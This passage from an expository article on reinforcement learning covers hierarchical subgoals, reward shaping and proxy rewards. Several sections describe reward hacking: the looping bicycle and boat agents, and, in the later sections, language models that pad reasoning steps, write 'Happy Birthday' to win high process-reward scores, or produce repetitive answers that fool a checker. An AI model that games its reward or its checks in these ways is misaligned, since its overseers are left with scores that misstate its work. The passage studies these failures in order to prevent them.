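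Other methods use hindsight relabelling, which replaces the original subgoal with the state the agent actually reached. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared this with HIRO's relabelling in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, averaging over five runs. Both sped up learning compared with no relabelling, and HIRO's version did better than the hindsight version.

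### Planning over a graph of landmarks

Instead of learning which subgoal to pick next, an agent can calculate it. Dietterich describes an early method by Leslie Kaelbling, which he tested on a 10 × 10 maze with 12 landmarks and a new start and goal in every episode. It works as follows:

1. Assign every cell to its nearest landmark, which divides the maze into regions.
2. Learn how to reach each landmark from anywhere in its own region or a neighbouring one, and at what cost.
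3. Treat the landmarks as points on a graph, with these short trips as the connections, and calculate the cheapest route between every pair of landmarks.
4. Learn how to reach each possible goal from anywhere in the same region.
5. For each nearby landmark, add up the cost of getting there, the cost of travelling from it to the landmark nearest the goal, and the cost of the last stretch. Head for the landmark with the lowest total.

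In one of Dietterich's examples, these three costs are 4, 12 and 2, for an estimate of 18 steps, although the shortest route takes 10. The estimate is too high because it includes the steps needed to visit every landmark on the way. The agent actually chooses a new landmark to aim for as soon as it crosses into a new region, so it doesn't visit most of them and takes a shorter route than planned.

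Value now only has to propagate within a region and its neighbours, and the graph search covers the rest of the distance. The method stores 6,070 values for this maze, compared with 40,000 for plain Q-learning over all pairs of start and goal. When Dietterich expressed it as a MAXQ hierarchy, the agent learned roughly three times as fast as with plain Q-learning, provided each subtask ignored irrelevant information. Its final routes were about one step longer on average.

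Kaelbling's landmarks were fixed points in a small maze. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) instead uses states from the agent's replay buffer, its store of past experience. A learned value function can supply the distances in such a graph because, as in Transitive RL, the value of reaching a state falls with every step needed to get there. The planner can then connect pairs of states that seem close, find the shortest path through them, and give the first state on that path to a lower-level policy as its subgoal.

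Planning in this way avoids the errors that build up when value passes through a long chain of updates, but it is sensitive to single mistakes. If the value function underestimates the distance between two states on either side of a wall, the search will plan a path through the wall and send the agent there. A shortest-path search tends to select distances that are too small, just as a maximum over actions tends to select values that are too high. Connecting only states that are very close together is therefore safer, because the estimates are most reliable at short distances.

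### Finding subgoals without a designer

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, treats finding subgoals as a problem for the agent, which has to discover useful structure in its own data. Researchers have tried several criteria for choosing subgoals. A good subgoal may be a state that the agent often visits in successful episodes but not in failed ones, a state that tends to come just before unfamiliar ones, or a state that connects two densely linked regions. It may also be an event that changes something important, such as picking up a key.

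In the corridor, neither frequent visits nor links between regions would distinguish the doorway from the other cells, because the agent visits every cell in every successful episode, and every cell separates the start from the goal.

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) argue in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that the main benefit of an option may be that it saves the agent from exploring a region thoroughly, but an agent usually has to explore the region before it can discover the option. Discovering the option is then worthwhile only if the agent can use it elsewhere. For example, an agent that has searched several empty rooms might learn to walk straight through the next one.

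### Does hierarchy make learning faster?

Jong and colleagues also questioned the evidence that discovered subgoals help. In a typical experiment, an agent learns normally for a while, picks out subgoals, and learns an option for each by replaying its stored experience. They copied this procedure in a four-room grid, but gave the agent the correct subgoals, the doorways, after 20 episodes. The agent immediately outperformed plain Q-learning. However, an agent without options improved just as much when it applied the same number of replay updates to its ordinary Q-values. Earlier experiments may therefore have measured the benefit of replay.

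The agent that started with perfect options for reaching every doorway did worse than the agent with no options. Its values all started at 0, so it chose at random until it found a reward. In this grid, half of its choices were options, and each took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. To get from a doorway to the goal, it had to choose at least five single steps in a row. The chance of choosing five in a row is 1 in 32, and most such sequences lead somewhere else.

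Two changes made the options useful. One was to introduce them after 20 episodes, when the agent already had some idea of where they helped. The other was to make them unavailable in the room with the goal.

High starting values removed both the harm and the benefit of options. They make the agent try every action until that action's estimated value falls, so it doesn't keep returning to the doorways, but it also has to try every poor alternative to a good option. In this experiment, agents with and without options learned at the same speed, even when one of the options led straight to the goal.

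The agent learned very quickly when options replaced single steps instead of being added to them. It could use only options until it reached the room with the goal, where it could use only single steps, so it never had to explore the other rooms cell by cell. This restriction was safe because the experimenters knew where the goal was. If the goal had been in the middle of another room, the agent might have found it only by chance.

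In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the claimed benefits of hierarchy separately on more complex simulated tasks that involved walking, navigation and object handling. Here too, most of the benefit came from better exploration, and little from making the policy easier to learn. They then designed exploration methods inspired by hierarchy for non-hierarchical agents, which performed competitively with hierarchical agents and were much simpler to build.

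The two findings are compatible. An agent that pursues one subgoal for a while travels farther than one that takes random single steps, which largely cancel out. This is useful if the subgoals lead to new places, but harmful if they keep drawing the agent back to the same doorway. A designer who wants only better exploration can probably get it with less effort than building a hierarchy takes.

### Long tasks learned from recordings

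In scaling experiments by Park and colleagues, choosing nearby subgoals helped agents that learned from a fixed set of recordings. Nearby goals probably helped by making the differences between actions easier to see. Exploration can't explain the gains, because these agents don't explore.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal 1,000 steps away, and γ = 0.99. A step in the right direction leaves 999 steps, and a step in the wrong direction leaves 1,001. The values of the two resulting states differ by only 0.00009 on a scale from 0 to −100, so a small error in a neural network's value estimates would hide the difference. If the agent is instead aiming for a subgoal 20 steps away, the values differ by 1.64, which is large enough for the lower level to learn which step is better.

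The upper level still has to pick the best subgoal for reaching a distant goal. If one subgoal leaves 1,000 steps to the goal and another leaves 1,010, their values differ by only 0.0004. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by treating every n recorded actions as an option. The target for a state's value comes from the state n steps later in the recording, and each option gives a reward of −1. With n = 10 and one factor of γ per option, the two subgoals are 100 and 101 options from the goal, and their values differ by 0.37, almost 900 times as much as before.

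The resulting values are no longer the returns of the original task. Sutton and colleagues' update preserves those returns by discounting with γᵏ and adding up every reward along the way. But the upper level only has to rank subgoals, and the paper reports that its estimates put states in the right order more consistently than one-step targets did. As with n-step returns, a detour in a recorded trajectory makes a state look further from the goal than it is.

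*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that hierarchical methods that learn from recorded data typically choose a new subgoal at every step. Unlike an agent following an option, the agent never commits to a subgoal, so it needs no rule for when to stop. Each decision is still easy because it depends on a nearby subgoal instead of the distant goal. Sutton and colleagues' agent could likewise benefit from options it never followed for more than one step.

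If the agent reconsiders its subgoal at every step, it may need subgoals only during training. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) proposes training a single policy for distant goals using policies for nearer ones. In the corridor, the best first step from cell 0 to the goal is also the best first step to the doorway. An agent that knows how to reach the doorway can therefore copy that step into its policy for reaching the goal, and afterwards act without choosing a subgoal.

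## What goes wrong when reaching a subgoal is simply rewarded?

Hierarchical methods mostly keep subgoal rewards out of the main task's values. Many designers take the simpler approach of adding a fixed bonus to the task reward whenever the agent reaches a subgoal. Such a bonus can change which policy is best.

### A bonus for the doorway

Suppose the corridor agent gets a bonus b each time it enters the doorway from cell 2. If it steps into the doorway, steps back and repeats this forever, its return from cell 2 is

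b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26b

If the agent collects the bonus b once and walks on to the goal, its return is b + 0.9³, or b + 0.729. Looping gives a higher return when b exceeds 0.171. With a bonus of 0.5, the return is 2.63 for looping and 1.23 for walking on, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

The limit depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.02, because the agent loses little by delaying the goal and values distant bonuses almost as much as immediate ones. Designers are most tempted to add bonuses in long tasks, which also need a high γ.

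Even a bonus below the limit can slow learning. An agent that steps at random usually finds the doorway long before the goal. Until it finds the goal, looping looks like the best plan however small the bonus is, and only exploratory steps can get the agent away from the doorway.

Paying the bonus once per episode removes the loop, provided the state records whether the agent has already collected it. But a one-time bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose a side passage leads from cell 0 to the goal in four steps and bypasses the doorway. Without a bonus, the passage is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the six-step corridor is worth 0.590. The agent enters the doorway on its third step, so the bonus adds 0.81b to the corridor's return and makes the corridor the better route once b exceeds 0.171. This is the same limit as before because the agent again gets one more bonus in exchange for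 reaching the goal two steps later.

A one-time bonus does less damage. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent takes the longer route but still reaches the goal, and its task return falls from 0.729 to 0.590. The policy that is best with the bonus included can never lose more task return than the size of the bonus.

### Agents that went round in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Circles of a certain size are also stable for a bicycle, which probably made this behaviour easier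 to learn.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states without discounting. Every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. If a step back also carried a penalty of 3, as it would with potential-based shaping, the round trip would give −2, the same as without any bonus. The missing penalty for moving away also explains the 20 failed runs in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments with a plain bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually train an agent that could balance and reach the goal.

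Ng, Harada and Russell report a similar problem with a soccer-playing agent. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession is important. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell trace such bugs to shaping rewards that are not potential-based.

The best-known example is a racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations,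 human feedback or other games, but did not report trying them on the boat.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That description fits if the task reward is for finishing the race. But according to OpenAI, the game does not directly reward progress around the course, and the agent was trained to maximise the game's score. Making the shaping reward potential-based would therefore not have helped on its own, because the designers would first have had to add a reward for finishing.

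### Rewards that stop when the task is done

An agent can also keep collecting a bonus by staying in the rewarded area. Suppose the designer gives the corridor agent a small reward c for every step that leaves it in cells 3 to 5, to show that it is past the doorway. In cell 5, the agent can finish and earn 1, or step back and forth and earn c forever, which is worth c / (1 − 0.9) = 10c. If c is more than 0.1, the agent does better by never finishing. It delays termination because reaching the goal ends the episode and, with it, the bonuses.

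Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, encountered a related problem when they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The reward at each step was 0.125 when the arm had its fingers around the brick, 0.25 when it held the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. In one failed version, the agent picked up the brick but did not stack it, because it would stop receiving the reward for grasping before it started receiving the reward for stacking.

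Stacking was still the better policy for an agent that could do it reliably. Suppose 100 steps remain and rewards are not discounted. Holding the brick earns 25. Trying to stack it earns almost 100 if the attempt succeeds and, at worst, nothing if the brick falls out of reach. In that worst case, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about a quarter of the time. An agent that has never stacked a brick is unlikely to succeed that often, so the bonus discouraged it from making the attempts it needed to learn.

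### Measures that the agent meets in an unintended way

In another of Popov and colleagues' failed versions, the agent flipped the brick over instead of picking it up because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point. If a program measures height at a point near the bottom of a brick, for example, the agent can raise that point by tipping the brick over, without grasping it.

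This differs from the bicycle's circles because the agent can exploit such a measure without repeating or delaying anything. Paying the reward only once would not help, since a single flip would still earn it. The direct solution is to correct the measure. A potential based on the faulty measure would still leave stacking as the best policy, though it might lead the agent to flip bricks early in training.

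Success is harder to measure correctly when a program has to judge it from images. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put itself between the camera and the object, which the learned reward model wrongly scored as a success.

### How well do people design rewards?

These examples show how bonuses can fail, but not how often they do. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

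The experimenters then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to train an agent in a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and must spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so drinking is a subgoal, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

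In 16 of the 30 submissions (53%), the best policy for the chosen rewards did not match the best policy for the task in at least some layouts. Most of these reward functions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

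The best policy under this seemingly sensible ranking was to stand at the water and drink forever. Drinking raises the reward from −1 to 0.3, a gain of 1.3, while eating adds only another 0.7. A trip to the food also risks many steps at −1 if the agent gets thirsty on the way. In the best reward functions from an earlier study of the same task, relieving thirst raised a hungry agent's reward by only 0.04, while being fed added at least 0.5. The reward for drinking was therefore too small to make staying at the water worthwhile.

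Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants set rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. Judging states this way treats reward as if it were value. An agent that has just drunk water is in a more promising state than a thirsty one, but rewarding it for being in that state gives it a reason to stay there.

Trial and error can also lead a designer to tune the reward to one learning algorithm. The experimenters trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. The rankings with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). One function produced a total score of about 94,000 with γ = 0.8 but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15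 had earlier tried one that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms.

The study used a single artificial task with a time limit, so 53% isn't an estimate of how often professional designers fail. But participants had only four numbers to choose, and there are many more ways to make mistakes in a reward function for a real robot. Almost all participants (97%) added rewards beyond the task reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

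### Reward code written by language models

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the reward function as code from a description of the task. They tested this in 13 environments, nine of them grid puzzles, and trained ten agents with PPO in most conditions. The table shows success rates over the last 100 training episodes in five of the puzzles. In the revised version, the program first trained an agent for 500 episodes and passed the results to the language model, which could then correct its code. The program did this up to three times.

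| Task | No added reward | Language model, first attempt | Language model, revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Corridor with a key | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Key, door and box | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Gap in lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

Added rewards helped most in tasks with several stages. In the key-and-door task, they took agents from almost complete failure to complete success. In the lava and four-room tasks, agents did best without them.

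The language model's first reward functions were unreliable. In the key-and-door task, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so some functions worked nearly every time and others hardly at all. One gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent collected a high total reward by walking in circles but solved the task only about 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99, as in these experiments, moving forward on three steps out of four yields a discounted return of about 1.5 in a long episode, more than the maximum of 1 for reaching the goal. Other functions failed because the language model misunderstood the action codes.

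To catch such failures, the program flagged any reward function that produced an average reward above 0.5 but a success rate below 20%. This kind of check needs a measure of success that is separate from the reward. It also gave false alarms. In a small test with three agents, removing the check raised success in the corridor task from 71% to 100%. Simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and flagged the reward function every time. The language model then deleted useful parts of its code.

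Much of the improvement probably came from telling the language model which mistakes to avoid. When it received only the average reward and success rate before each revision, agents succeeded 69% of the time in the key-and-door task and 12% in the corridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised these rates to 88% and 71%. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models this list and a full description of the task from the start. Revising the code brought no statistically significant improvement for any of them. First attempts by Claude Opus 5, the most successful of the three in the corridor task, led to success rates of 91% in the key-and-door task and 84% in the corridor.

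### When can a proxy reward be hacked?

A reward that stands in for what the designer really wants is called a proxy. The task reward plus a doorway bonus is a proxy for the task reward. Skalse and colleagues define exactly when optimising a proxy could make things worse. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

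J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

For example, a robot has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as each policy always cleans the same rooms. This is because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms the proxy rewards.

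This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the kitchen every day, and another cleans the attic on one day in ten and otherwise does nothing. The owner gets an average reward of 1 per day from the first and 0.1 from the second. The proxy reward averages 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the second robot scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse for the owner.

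Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Small changes to a random policy can shift these frequencies in any direction, including one that raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. If it can choose only from a finite set, such as all deterministic policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward and doesn't give them all the same return.

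Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. A bonus can fail it even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. With a doorway bonus of 0.1, walking straight to the goal is still the best policy in the corridor. But compare an agent that loops at the doorway forever with one that waits ten steps in cell 0 and then walks to the goal:

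| Policy | Task return | Return with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Loop forever | 0 | 0.426 |
| Wait ten steps, then walk to the goal | 0.206 | 0.234 |

An agent that switches from the second policy to the first raises its return with the bonus and never reaches the goal again.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. Under their definition, a proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies differently, however unlikely the agent is to find those policies. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues with deliberately imperfect proxies, in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. Hacking can also appear suddenly, with the true return first rising along with the proxy return and then collapsing. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using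 them to train a policy in a safe setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which restates the definition, such a proxy is hackable if the best policy for it has a lower true return than the base policy. If the base policy is the coin-tossing corridor agent, whose task return is 0.109, a proxy with a doorway bonus of 0.1 is not hackable, because the best policy for it still has a task return of 0.590. With a bonus of 0.5, the proxy is hackable, because the best policy loops and earns no task return. A proxy with a one-time bonus that diverts the agent from the side passage is not hackable, although the bonus lengthens the agent's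 route. This definition distinguishes a serious failure from a small loss, but the result depends on the choice of base policy.

### The case for direct bonuses

Despite these problems, designers usually reward subgoals directly. Booth and colleagues say that sparse rewards are rare in practice, and Wang and colleagues say that most reward shaping uses bonuses for particular subgoals. Many robot controllers have learned successfully from such rewards. A designer can write a bonus without estimating values, and if it fails, the reason is often obvious from a recording of the agent's behaviour.

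Popov and colleagues needed direct rewards to train a robot arm to stack one brick on another. With only a reward for stacking, agents that started with both bricks on the table learned nothing. Adding a reward for grasping let them learn to grasp, though slowly. A further reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the agents still didn't learn to stack. They learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second. Trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

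This form of reward was probably safer than a bonus for each arrival at a subgoal. The arm received at most 0.5 per step before the bricks were stacked and 1 per step afterwards, and success didn't end the episode, so a skilled agent had no reason to stay at an earlier stage or go back to one.

Popov and colleagues also trained agents without bonuses by starting each episode at a random point in a successful attempt by an agent that had already learned the task. Some episodes began just before success, so the new agent could learn from only the reward for stacking. All ten agents learned the task within a million steps, less than an hour of experience for 16 robots. Changing the starting point doesn't change the reward for any behaviour, so it can't create a loop that the agent can repeat for extra reward. But the method requires a person or a trained agent that can already do much of the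 task.

Sometimes the designer wants to change the best behaviour, for example to make a robot move more smoothly or avoid a risky shortcut. Suppose the side passage in the corridor example is slippery. A direct penalty of 0.2 for entering it lowers its return from 0.729 to 0.529, so the agent takes the corridor, which is worth 0.590. A potential can't change which route is best, as the example of the risky route past the lava showed. The designer must choose the size of the penalty carefully. A penalty of 0.1 would leave the passage as the better route, while a penalty of 0.25 for every step along either route would make standing still the best policy.

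A penalty like this is part of the task reward, so the designer can still add a potential to speed up learning without cancelling the penalty.

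## Do step-by-step rewards for language models work as shaping?

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems usually earns a reward only for a correct final answer. It may write dozens of lines before then, so designers have the same reason to reward progress as they had with the bicycle and the robot arm. Papers on several recent methods cite the theorem on potential-based shaping, which guarantees that certain added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Whether that guarantee holds depends on how training uses the step rewards.

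### A partial answer as a state

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto language models. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of one, although methods that reward reasoning steps treat a whole step as one action. Each action is added to the end of the existing text, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The reward is typically zero until the answer ends. Designers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 because every answer has a finite length.

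The model's text only grows, so it can't return to an earlier state as the corridor agent could, but it can keep adding steps that contribute nothing. With γ = 1, delaying the final answer doesn't reduce the reward for it. In the corridor, discounting kept a small doorway bonus from changing the best policy. Without discounting, any fixed bonus per step makes the longest permitted correct answer earn the most. If the bonus is 0.02, a wrong answer with 51 extra steps earns more than a correct one without them.

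Most current methods learn from the full return of each answer, as Monte Carlo learning does, without a learned value function. GRPO, a popular example, has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer then gets the same credit. If the model writes nine sound steps and makes a fatal mistake in the tenth, GRPO makes all ten less likely.

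### Process reward models

A process reward model is meant to solve this problem by scoring each step, given the question and the steps before it. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish step scores that measure whether the step itself is correct from those that estimate how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer from that step.

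Human raters can judge whether each step is correct, as they did for PRM800K, a widely used dataset of labelled reasoning steps. A program can instead estimate a step's chance of success by completing the solution from that step several times, as Prakash and Buvanesh did. If three of eight completions are correct, the step's score is 0.375. This method needs no raters, but it takes a lot of computation, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting labels are often worse than human ones. Designers also have to decide where one step ends and the next begins, which is difficult because models write in many styles.

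Process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among several finished answers. Liu and colleagues find their advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where they can lead to severe reward hacking. This makes sense because a scoring error affects selection only if one of the finished answers happens to trigger it. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, so it can make a rare error common.

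### Three steps or six

Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to every reasonable step, and the training program adds up the scores. A correct answer in three steps earns 2.7, and the same solution padded to six steps earns 5.4. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct final answer doesn't solve the problem, because five reasonable steps followed by a wrong last step with a score of 0.1 earn 4.6, while the correct three-step answer earns 3.7.

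The program could instead give each step a reward equal to the change in the estimated chance of success. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of success before it writes anything.

| Answer | Chance after each step | Reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, correct | 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Six steps, correct | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | 0, 0.3, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 | 0.8 |
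| Six steps, wrong | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0, 0.2, 0, −0.7 | −0.2 |

If each step's reward is the change in the estimate, the rewards telescope to the last estimate minus the first, so padding with extra steps doesn't raise the total. Errors in the intermediate estimates also cancel. If an estimate of 0.5 should have been 0.4, one step receives 0.1 too much and the next receives 0.1 too little.

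An error in the last number doesn't cancel. In the table, a program checks the final answer and sets that number to 1 or 0, so the step rewards redistribute the task reward, as in RUDDER. If a process reward model supplies the last number instead, a wrong answer that it rates at 0.95 earns 0.75 in step rewards. Strict potential-based shaping avoids this by setting the potential to zero at the end. Every answer then gets a total shaping reward of −0.2, so only the task reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

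However, shaping of this kind does less than designers may hope when the program uses full returns. The return from any point in the answer is

final reward − Φ(text so far)

The potential depends only on what the model has already written, so it is the same for every possible next step. It acts as a baseline, a number the program subtracts to reduce noise. If the chance of success is already 0.7, a success counts as 0.3 and a failure as −0.7, so the model learns little from succeeding where it usually succeeds. This benefit disappears in GRPO, which uses only the total for each answer. All answers in a group start from the same problem, so shaping adds the same amount, such as −0.2, to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

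The arithmetic is the same for an agent that spends a hundred turns repairing a program. A bonus of 0.02 per tool use adds up to 2, twice the reward for a successful repair. A one-time bonus for a milestone, such as reproducing the bug, avoids this, but an agent that reproduces the bug and gives up still keeps the bonus unless it is subtracted at the end. Yang and colleagues note that some researchers expect learned value functions to help with such long tasks. A value function could carry value back from a milestone without any bonus, but this kind of bootstrapping is largely unexplored for language models.

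### The sum rule and the minimum rule

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the usual sum of future step scores with a minimum rule, under which an answer is worth only as much as its worst step. With this rule, all steps up to the worst one get its score as their return, and later steps get 0. The researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

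Suppose three steps score 0.8, −0.6 and 0.3. Under the sum rule, their returns are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.3, so training encourages the first step even though it led to a mistake. Under the minimum rule, the returns are −0.6, −0.6 and 0. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so padding an answer doesn't help and short answers have an advantage.

Training the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with the sum rule collapsed at step 25, with or without checked final answers. Average accuracy fell from 39.5% before training to around 30% by step 80. Training with the minimum rule stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests with the minimum rule. In the last column, the program checked final answers for only a tenth of the problems.

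| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores and some checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Models trained with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests as models trained with checked answers alone. The best average score, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small test of 40 problems, where the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, all three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. For the other two starting models, the combined method still leads checked answers alone by about three points when that test is left out.

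Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking. With the sum rule, the model learned to plan without solving anything. In one training example, it wrote three planning steps and then six calculation steps that contained mistakes. The plan scored well and the wrong calculations scored badly, so training made planning more likely and calculation less likely.

In the second kind, the model put its whole answer into one very long step because of the way the program compared answers within a group. In the third, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't take into account that nothing follows. A harmless remark can get a high score because it contains no error.

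The third kind appeared in every experiment that used step scores alone. With the minimum rule, it began at training step 270 in the main run. The accuracy figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't include the later damage. Checking answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems greatly reduced the hacking.

Even the combined method failed in a run with doubled step scores. At training step 361, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checking program accepted as correct. Training collapsed four steps later. Giving such answers a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

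Cheng and colleagues identify summing the step rewards as the main cause of the reward hacking. This is right when each reward rates how good a step is, but summing the changes in a single estimate does not reward adding unnecessary steps.

### Progress measured with another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, pay for changes in the chance of success, but they measure this chance with a second model called the prover. During training, the score of a step is

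Q(after the step) + α × [P(after the step) − P(before the step)]

Q is the chance that the model in training will succeed from that point, and P is the chance that the prover would. The number α sets how much the prover counts.

The part in brackets is a difference of potentials, but the method credits each step only with its own difference. Potential-based shaping would also count the differences at all later steps, and these would cancel the effect on the choice of step. Because the method omits these later differences, the prover can change which step training favours.

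For example, suppose α is 1 and the prover has a 65% chance of success before a step. After step X, the model would succeed 60% of the time and the prover 50%. After step Y, the model would succeed 50% of the time and the prover 80%. X scores 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 and Y scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, so training favours Y even though the model currently does better after X. This helps if Y begins a better approach that the model hasn't yet learned to complete, but hurts if only the prover can make use of Y.

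If the model being trained were its own prover, the difference in brackets would measure how much better a step is than the model's average step. Ordinary training on final answers already estimates this, so the extra term would only make each update larger.

A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can succeed from almost anywhere. If the model merely restates the question, a strong prover's chance is the same before and after. A very weak prover almost always fails, so it can't distinguish between steps. One way to get a prover of medium strength is to let the original model try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct:

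chance with K tries = 1 − (1 − chance with one try)ᴷ

If the model has a 10% chance of success after one step and a 30% chance after another, four tries raise these chances to 34% and 76%, which roughly doubles the gap. With 32 tries, they rise to 97% and almost 100%, and the gap nearly disappears.

Setlur and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, each update improves the model by at least a certain amount. This minimum is larger when the prover's scores differ more between the model's possible steps, and smaller when the prover's and the model's assessments of which steps are good differ sharply.

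They trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Compared with rewarding only final answers, progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7 percentage points and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The best prover for both models was the smaller one before reinforcement learning, even though the models in training soon overtook it. The trained 2-billion-parameter model could solve problems that its starting version had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

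In these experiments, the prover could complete some answers, unlike the model in Prakash and Buvanesh's first runs on the hard graphs, where progress rewards failed. Rewarding progress, meaning the change in the prover's chance of success, also matters. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance itself under a strong prover, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

### Two methods built on the shaping formula

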